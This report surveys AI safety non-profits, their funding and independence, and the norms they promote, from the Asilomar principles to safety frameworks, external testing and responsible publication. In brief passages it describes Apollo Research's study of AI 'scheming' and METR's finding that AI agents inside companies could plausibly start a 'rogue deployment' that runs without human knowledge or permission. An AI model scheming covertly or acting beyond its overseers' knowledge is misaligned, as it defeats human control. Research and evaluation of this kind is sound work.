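# The ethical guidelines, transparency norms and research practices that AI safety groups promote, and how well they have worked

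## The groups, the norms they promote and how to judge them

AI safety groups are non-profit organisations, outside government and the AI companies, that campaign, do research or test AI models to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence. They worry mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or comparable damage, for example from weapons built with an AI system's help or from an AI system that escapes human control. Most of their work therefore concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

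Since the 2010s, these groups have asked researchers and companies to follow voluntary norms, or rules of conduct that the law doesn't require. The norms range from broad ethical principles to narrow requests, such as asking a company to publish its rules for whistleblowers. Some companies kept their commitments, others later changed the terms, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have turned a few of the norms into law.

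### Campaigners, watchdogs and testers

The Future of Life Institute, the oldest of the campaigning groups, began in 2014, and Musk paid for its first grants to academic researchers. It owes its present size to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, which InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values at $665.8 million. That gift now largely funds the institute. Its income in 2023 was about $625,000, while the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page shows spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

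Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist, founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022 to do both research and advocacy. Its early backer was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy gave the center $5.16 million in 2022 (*Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*) and an exit grant of $1.87 million, about a year's running costs, in 2023 (*Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*).

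PauseAI is more of a street movement. According to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started it in Utrecht in May 2023 to stop the development of more powerful general AI until people know how to build it safely. Sneha Revanur created Encode in July 2020, while still in high school, and the group now lobbies legislators from an office in Washington.

The watchdogs are smaller. Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024 to press individual companies about their conduct. In a funding appeal, Manifund's *The Midas Project*, Johnston reported being the group's only full-time employee and starting it with less than $25,000. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports company insiders who want to raise a concern.

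METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best known of the testers and researchers. It measures what AI systems can do when working on their own. It started as a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and split off in December 2023. METR is funded by donations, and its first large sum came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Apollo Research, which started in 2023 with $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023), looks for "scheming", its word for an AI system covertly pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy. Allan Dafoe founded it at Oxford in 2018, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021.

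Apollo Research no longer fits the definition of an AI safety group given above. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and had raised money from investors to build monitoring products (Apollo Research, 2026). It reserved board seats for "mission directors" with no ties to the company or its funders. Most of its work relevant to this section dates from its non-profit years.

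### How independent are they?

Nearly all of these groups refuse money from AI companies, but they draw the line in different places. The Future of Life Institute takes nothing from governments or from companies that are trying to build human-level AI. Encode's *Donate* page rules out donations from corporations and from executives of frontier AI companies, but Encode has accepted gifts from rank-and-file staff at all of those companies. METR has become stricter. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to donations from company employees other than senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all gifts from frontier company employees, though it does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies.

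Apollo Research took the opposite position on fees, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a company should generally pay market rates for having its models tested, as in other industries. Apollo takes no payment that depends on the result, and it keeps any employee with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

Refusing fees only partly secures a tester's independence, because the tester still depends on companies for access. METR has been unusually frank about this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed that any of the four could have withdrawn silently partway through. The report also said that METR set a fairly high bar before contesting a redaction, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was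 neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented under the report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right, and it applies to Apollo at least as much. METR has never claimed to be an auditor or a source of meaningful oversight, and according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it did not intend to present itself as either.

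People also move between the two sides. GovAI's alumni work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and GovAI's *Conflict of Interest*, an older statement, lists Dafoe as chair of its advisory board while he held a senior post at DeepMind. Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a speaker profile from a Singapore conference, gives his pay as a symbolic one-dollar salary with no equity. The Center for AI Safety also hired its president from xAI in June 2026, as it announced in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Such ties bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they also make it awkward to criticise a former or future colleague.

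The groups also depend on a few donors. Open Philanthropy paid for the start of Apollo, supported the Center for AI Safety and supplied most of GovAI's early funding. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists another $3 million for GovAI in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of that company's safety policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given money to METR, GovAI and Encode. The Future of Life Institute funds Encode and, according to its *PauseAI US* (2026), gave $200,000 to PauseAI's American sister organisation. Groups that sign the same letter are therefore not always independent of one another.

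A big donor does not necessarily direct a group's decisions, though. Buterin has no say in the institute's decisions and has publicly disagreed with them. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he fears large political campaigns about AI could end in authoritarian measures or a global backlash.

OpenAI has pressed hardest on who funds its critics. During its lawsuit with Musk, it sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The recipients called this intimidation. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.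 The published funding records show only a weak, indirect link between Musk and Encode. Musk gave money to the Future of Life Institute in its early years, and the institute is one of Encode's several funders.

### What they ask for

The earliest norms were general ethical principles for how people should develop AI. The standard example is the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference.

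Care in publishing means that before researchers release a finding, they should consider whether somebody could use it to do harm. Apollo Research practises what it calls differential publishing. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify doing so.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time.

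A system card, or model card, is the report a company publishes with a new model, covering its abilities, test results and safeguards. Companies decide how much to include, so the groups have tried to set a minimum. METR staff helped write one such standard, STREAM, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It sets out what a company should disclose so that readers can judge how rigorous its tests were, and so far it focuses on chemical and biological weapons.

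External testing means that people outside the company look for dangerous abilities or behaviour. For its 2026 assessment, METR got access to the four companies' most capable internal models, the raw text of their reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. Later that year, Apollo Research announced a closer arrangement, described in its *About Apollo*, in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI for four months and report publicly.

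A company's whistleblowing policy sets out how staff may report danger or wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. A company can publish a decent policy and still weaken it in practice. The Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), scored Meta's policy reasonably well but judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company.

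### Why voluntary rules, and why competition strains them

There was little law to enforce. Even in February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to write parts of it into law. According to the report, legislators hesitate because AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed.

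The companies had the expertise, since only they had the newest models and knew how they had trained them. Barnes notes that the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on such details, which is why METR has to compete with the companies on pay to hire people who could otherwise work for them. A company writing a voluntary policy could use its inside knowledge and update the policy as fast as its models changed. Anthropic had revised its own policy at least four times by February 2026. But companies can also use this freedom to weaken their rules.

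Competition gives a company a reason to skip safeguards. Suppose that companies A and B each expect to earn 10 from their next model, and that a safeguard costs 3, mostly through delay. If only one company skips the safeguard, it reaches the market first and takes 4 from its rival. Each skipped safeguard also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which lowers both companies' expected earnings by 4.

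| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A earns 7, B earns 7 | A loses 1, B earns 10 |
| **A skips it** | A earns 10, B loses 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by 3 if it skips. A gets 10 instead of 7 if B doesn't skip, and 2 instead of losing 1 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2 each, when they could have had 7 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table does not include the public, who would suffer much of the damage from an accident.

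A voluntary norm can help by changing the payoffs. If a company loses 4 in customers, staff and goodwill by breaking a public promise, then keeping the safeguard is the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 4 would have the same effect. But a company can argue its way out of a bad reputation more easily than out of a fine, and the prize for getting ahead may grow until a loss of 4 is no longer enough to deter it.

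Something like this happened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, sets out the company's reasoning: if it slowed down to build safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead. Anthropic is claiming a motive missing from the table, that falling behind would be bad for everyone's safety as well as for itself. Several companies believe they are the responsible one, and any of them can make the same argument. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real and conclude that Anthropic should therefore be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

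### Five tests

The same five questions apply to every norm in the chapters that follow. Safety frameworks show how far apart the answers can be.

*Adoption* means that companies agreed to the norm. Frameworks do well on this measure, with 12 companies publishing or updating one in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. *Compliance* means that companies then did what they had agreed to, which is harder to find out when the company writes the rules, runs the tests and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund say of Anthropic's newer reports that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". *Durability* means that the norm lasted under competition. The promise to pause did not last at Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or voided such pledges. *Uptake into law* means that legislators made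 the norm binding. They did so in part, since Williams and Freund trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act back to these company frameworks.

*Effect* means what would not have happened without the norm. It is by far the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what developers would have done without the safety groups. METR can fairly say that it prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured abilities, and that many developers later adopted policies built on it. But those developers also had customers to reassure, governments asking questions and employees who shared the groups' fears, so some of them might have written a similar policy anyway. People also move back and forth between the groups and the companies, so it is often unclear which side an idea came from.

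Success is also hard to see. A promise to pause is meant to prevent a disaster, and if none happens, there is no record of why. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever really pause. If they were right, the promise may have changed very little, or it may have led people to work more carefully so that they would never have to pause. A pledge that looked firmer than it was could also have done harm by making legislators feel less need to act. The campaigners are often unsure themselves whether their work is succeeding. Revanur told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that Encode often puts a lot of resources into efforts and finds out only afterwards that they failed.

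The best evidence tends to come from narrow requests, where a group asked one company for one thing and the company responded soon after. In its first months, The Midas Project called on an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous abilities. The startup published an acceptable use policy, which the campaign had not asked for but may well have caused. In the appeal on Manifund, Johnston judged that the campaign had not yet been strong enough.

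## Ethical principles: the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements about how people should develop AI and what they should use it for. They came out of an invitation-only conference that the Future of Life Institute held in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) puts the attendance at over 100. At the conference, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the philosopher Nick Bostrom sat on a panel about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

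### Drafting by consensus

The organisers collected existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, listed the views they found on how to manage the technology, and condensed the overlapping views into draft principles. Before the conference they surveyed participants and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups reviewed the draft, added several new principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. Everyone present then rated each version in a final survey. The organisers kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

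Such a high bar made the list easy to sign. Any wording that more than a tenth of participants objected to was dropped, which probably explains why so many of the final principles are general. Some signers still had doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against assuming any upper limit on AI's abilities, but thought it implied that superhuman AI was close and so distracted people from more likely problems such as job losses. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers promised little, saying they hoped the principles would serve as "aspirational goals" and give people something to discuss.

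The principles fall into three groups. The first five, on research issues, cover the aims and funding of research and how researchers should work with policymakers and each other. The next thirteen, on ethics and values, cover topics including safety, privacy, human control and the sharing of benefits. The last five, on longer-term issues, concern catastrophic risks and superintelligence.

Three of the 23 bear directly on what AI companies have done since. The wording here is from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

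- Principle 5, on avoiding races: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."
- Principle 18, on weapons: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."
- Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system makes itself better and the better version then repeats the process. Developers must place any system designed to do this rapidly under "strict safety and control measures". The same goes for systems designed to copy themselves.

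### Who signed, and what California endorsed

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose researchers helped develop them. The institute now counts 5,720 signatures. The signers included Hassabis, Musk, Google's Jeff Dean, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Nguyen also lists OpenAI's Sam Altman among the signers and endorsers. Signing did not commit a signer's employer to anything, so Hassabis's signature put Google under no obligation.

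The main official endorsement came from California. In April 2018, state Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting the principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. Both houses passed it with no votes against, the Senate on 30 August. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this a historic step, but conceded that the principles created no enforceable policies.

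Five years later, legislators proposed an almost identical resolution. ChatGPT had by then made AI a subject of daily news, but no organisation registered support or opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023). Organisations probably didn't expect the resolution to burden them. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0 and it went to a Senate committee, after which Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) records no further vote.

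### What the signers did next

Principle 5 is the hardest of the three to test. The companies are racing. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Nguyen that former colleagues now run large corporations racing to build human-level AI, and that they put shareholders ahead of safety. Aguirre campaigns against these companies, but their own leaders describe the competition in similar terms. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote of a "global competition" for AI leadership.

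Principle 5 rules out cutting corners on safety standards, but it doesn't rule out a race. To show a breach, a critic would need an agreed standard and evidence that a company had skimped on it to get ahead, and in 2017 the companies had no common standards. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause probably comes closest to a breach, because the company openly gave competition as a reason. But Anthropic was changing its own rule, and the company did not exist when the others signed.

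The record on weapons is clearer, mostly because Google made a much more specific promise of its own. In 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, the company let the contract lapse and published AI principles. These included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed those promises on 4 February 2025. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the new page with screenshots of the old one and could see exactly what had been removed. The privacy group EPIC called this breaking a promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

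Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar principles, co-wrote the blog post explaining the change. The post argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, according to Fortune (2025). This is a serious argument, and many people who dislike arms races accept it. But arms races usually start through the same reasoning, because each side believes it should be ahead.

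A year later, in late February 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over whether the military could use its AI in lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight. Within days OpenAI had won its own Pentagon contract, which Nguyen describes as throwing Anthropic "under the bus". Nguyen also reports that the United States used tools powered by Anthropic's AI in the killing of Iran's supreme leader shortly afterwards.

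Nobody can show that Google or OpenAI broke principle 18, because it doesn't specify who must avoid the arms race or what would count as taking part. A company can sell software to one country's armed forces, even software that helps choose targets, and say that a human still decides when to fire. It can also say that the race began before it joined. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the principles, said in 2017 that militaries around the world were already in an arms race.

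The Future of Life Institute seems to have decided against relying on the companies. During the Pentagon dispute, its co-founder Max Tegmark said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. In September 2026, the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding autonomous weapons treaty to begin that November.

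Principle 22 has a similar problem. A company that uses AI agents to write much of the code for its next model can say that the principle doesn't apply, because it designed the agents to write software, not to improve themselves. If the principle does apply, the company can point to its safety framework as the strict measures, since the principle specifies none. Both the company and its critics can cite METR's finding that a rogue deployment was plausible but would not have been robust.

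### Whether codes of ethics change decisions

Principles might still influence individuals. An engineer who has read them may refuse a bad order or notice a problem that others miss, even if no company ever admits a breach. No experiment has tested whether the Asilomar principles have this effect, but McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested a similar document, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM, a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and says that the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions.

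The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, many taken from questions programmers had posted online. For each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

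The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 dilemmas, in either group. In one dilemma, a developer with work to finish could copy company data onto a personal drive and take it home, or stay late at the office. Of the professionals who saw the code, 41 out of 49 chose to stay late, compared with 47 out of 56 of those who didn't see it, or 84 per cent in both cases. To check whether students had ignored the code, the researchers repeated the analysis without those who had barely looked at it, and the result held.

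*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) overstates this result when it concludes that the effect of ethics guidelines on technology workers is "almost zero". The comparison group had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what a written code adds to a general appeal, which may well be little. With around 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody risked angering a manager or losing a job. A code may matter most when those risks are real, because it gives an employee a respectable reason to refuse.

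Earlier research outside computing is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 review, cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions.

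One dilemma in the 2018 experiment closely followed the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would have written the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write it (p = 0.013). Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and perhaps students who follow the news are more careful anyway. Still, a vivid example of what went wrong may influence engineers more than a list of principles.

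Procedures may help too. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, had developers work through RESOLVEDD, a method borrowed from business ethics. The developers took more responsibility for ethical questions, even though they had no personal desire to use the method. Law seems to have a similar effect. In the industry study *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers considered ethics important in principle but remote from their daily problems, and regulation forced them to take it into account.

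Developers now also write ethical instructions for AI systems themselves. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, 2026) examined 40,079 files that software projects use to instruct AI coding agents, and found ethics-related statements in 39.4 per cent of them. Most of these statements protect the people working on the project, while public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. It has not yet been tested whether the agents follow these instructions.

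### The 1975 precedent and its critics

The institute's choice of venue recalled a well-known effort by biologists to make their research safer. In the early 1970s Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed putting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried about what might escape from the laboratory. In 1974 a committee under Berg called for a halt to recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until people understood the hazards better. Biologists complied, in the first voluntary moratorium in their field. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar for four days and agreed on safeguards that would let the work resume. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned the safeguards into guidelines for the research it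 funded.

Many scientists remember the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model of responsible self-regulation. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the people who wanted to do the research decided which risks counted, and limited the discussion to laboratory safety, where they were the experts. The scientists saw avoiding strict regulation as one of the conference's successes. The public was expected to wait and trust them. Some of the original organisers later had doubts too. At a meeting 25 years later, participants agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology, because commercial interests had grown too strong and opinion too divided.

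Blue and Hogan argue that the Future of Life Institute copied the faults of this model. It invited the people who were building AI, let them write the principles and then presented the result to everybody else. It opened an online discussion only after the text was finished. The process excluded some researchers as well as the general public. Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and had attended the institute's 2015 conference, was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017), he refused to sign because the principles did not require developers to disclose the purpose and workings of advanced AI. Without that requirement, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague principles sensibly. His objection was a good one, given what happened to Google's weapons pledge.

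Other parts of the critique are weaker. Blue and Hogan write that much of the conference dealt with ways to get around regulation, but one session description they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. The institute also welcomed the support of an elected legislature in 2018, which a group trying to keep government out would be unlikely to do.

The two conferences also differed in how their conclusions could be enforced, and this probably did more damage than the guest list. The 1975 safeguards went to an agency that funded the research and could attach conditions to its money. Nobody had similar power over the AI companies in 2017, and the principles contained little that a funder could have enforced. Biologists had also stopped work before they met, whereas the Future of Life Institute did not call for a pause in AI until 2023, six years after the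 principles.

### The case for a first step

Defenders of the principles can reply that nobody meant them to serve as law, and that researchers and companies had to agree that racing and catastrophic risk were real problems before anyone could ask them for thresholds or test results. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the principles as "formative" for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. The institute has an interest in saying so, but Blue and Hogan, who dislike the principles, also accept that they set the agenda for later frameworks.

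The best evidence for this reply is the 2023 pause letter, which quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources" and complained that this was not happening. Campaigners could cite a sentence that leading figures in the industry had already accepted, which is a modest but useful result. The more exacting norms that followed, such as safety frameworks and the institute's own AI Safety Index, set expectations that an outsider can check, which hardly any of the 23 principles do. METR and the companies might well have developed safety frameworks without Asilomar, since none of the principles ties safeguards to measured abilities.

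### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a new set of principles. This time it invited church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive activists, but nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events she had watched corporate interests use their size and money to take over the discussion. The new declaration repeats so many of Asilomar's themes that it looks like a second try, though Aguirre said it was not an attempt to redo Asilomar.

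The declaration was drafted in much the same way as the Asilomar principles. The Future of Life Institute ran several workshops and then brought a larger group together to ratify the text, and even the least popular item won 94 per cent approval. Participants did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The agenda in the institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) shows that the institute also wrote the preamble. The declaration therefore answers half of Blue and Hogan's complaint, since the participants came from a much wider range of society but the same organisation still chose them.

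Published on 4 March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, and many of them are far more demanding than their predecessors:

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Develop it only for the benefit of all humanity | Prohibit it until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
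| Self-improving AI | Apply strict safety and control measures | Do not design systems that can improve themselves autonomously |
| Harm caused by AI | It should be possible to find out why | It should be possible to find out why and who is responsible |
| Developers' responsibility | They have a moral stake in how people use AI | They are legally liable, and executives face criminal penalties in the worst cases |
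| Human control | Humans choose whether to delegate decisions | The same, with an off-switch on powerful systems |

Most of the items in the right-hand column would require legislation. The signers explicitly want independent oversight and "not industry self-regulation". A few of the 33 are as vague as any of the 2017 principles. One, for example, says AI development should prioritise "solving real problems".

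*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mix of first signers, including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the American Federation of Teachers; and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Bengio and Russell, who had signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, signed this declaration too. The signers also include at least one person from the industry, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later joined Microsoft. By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations supported the declaration, including Encode, one of the institute's grantees.

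Some supporters qualified their endorsement. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, backed "the spirit" of the principles and added its own statement on workers' rights. The Project Liberty Institute wanted more detail on liability.

To show that the public agrees, the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. In its *New Poll* (2026), 80 per cent preferred AI under human control with strong oversight, and 10 per cent preferred fast development with light rules. The first option also promised to protect children and privacy, so it was likely to win. The separate question on superintelligence is better evidence. On that question, 69 per cent supported a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, and 9 per cent disagreed.

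Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, told Nguyen that the declaration is supposed to work by putting pressure on lawmakers, who can ignore one union on one issue but will get nervous if unions, churches and political opponents all make the same demand. This strategy depends on the opponents continuing to work together. Humans First, a signatory group whose senior fellow Joe Allen had been in New Orleans, held a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall in March. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the group relaunched a month later as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives".

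## Responsible publication: deciding what research to release

Principles like the Asilomar list give little help to a researcher who has just built something dangerous. For example, a company can use a program that finds security flaws to repair its own software, but a criminal can use the same program to break into that software. If the researcher publishes the program, both get it on the same day. People call this kind of work dual-use.

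Publication is also hard to undo. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's permission. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

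There are several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and a publisher can combine them:

| Option | What the publisher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Waits before publishing | Somebody else may publish the same thing first |
| Partial disclosure | Reports the result but leaves out code or key steps | Other scientists can't check the work, and a skilled attacker may fill the gaps |
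| Staged release | Starts with a weaker version or a few chosen users, then widens access | The full version may leak, and the publisher decides who gets it early |
| Private warning | Tells the people at risk before anyone else | It helps only if they can fix the problem |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It had built four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights), but published only the smallest because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the next two in May and August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that bigger models generally write better, so OpenAI could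 watch what people did with a small one before deciding whether to release the next.

The company spent the nine months examining the models' risks. It gave four research institutions access to the larger models to study how terrorists might use them, how well readers and software could detect model-written text, and what biases the models had. In May it published samples of text from all four versions so that outsiders could train detectors without having the largest models. It also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

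People on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. Most of them seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to media attention after the launch, so publicity about the danger may have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. They also admitted that they could not see what skilled criminals or states were doing, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

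This was decent evidence for releasing the largest version in November, since the public had been using a version half its size since August. It doesn't show whether OpenAI needed to hold anything back in February, because people couldn't misuse the versions it withheld.

The delay also depended on other people's restraint. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November OpenAI accepted that "motivated actors can still replicate results" whatever it decided. Still, other developers followed OpenAI's example without having agreed to. The team behind GROVER, another text generator, released it in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its language models private.

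### MIRI's private-by-default research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, had gone further a few months earlier. Its *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Apollo Research's differential publishing works in much the same way.

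MIRI mainly worried that understanding AI well enough to make it safe might also help people make it more powerful. It compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes a calculation's answer more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the computation, so whoever discovered it could safely tell everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers drew on it to develop the machine learning systems that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

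Another, more practical reason was that its researchers had noticed they were avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside.

MIRI said it expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money, collaborate and get useful criticism, and it called these drawbacks substantial. Outsiders also can't judge whether the policy worked, because an institute withholding a dangerous discovery looks the same to them as one that has discovered nothing important.

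In 2018 MIRI also said that influencing the wider field was not its focus, but by 2024 it had turned towards policy and public outreach. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change and agreed that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

OpenAI and MIRI each set rules for their own work. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, set a rule for all of its more than 9,000 submissions.

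The idea came from 12 computing researchers. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) compared their field to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments and never mentioned side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to require every paper to discuss its reasonably foreseeable effects on society, good and bad, and to support the discussion with evidence. As a first rule of thumb, authors would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant news coverage.

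They thought conferences should accept a rigorous paper even if it would do more harm than good, but that a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or promotion. They were stricter about grant proposals, arguing that taxpayers should not have to fund research that would hurt them.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. They also expected some authors to paste in standard phrases, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing.

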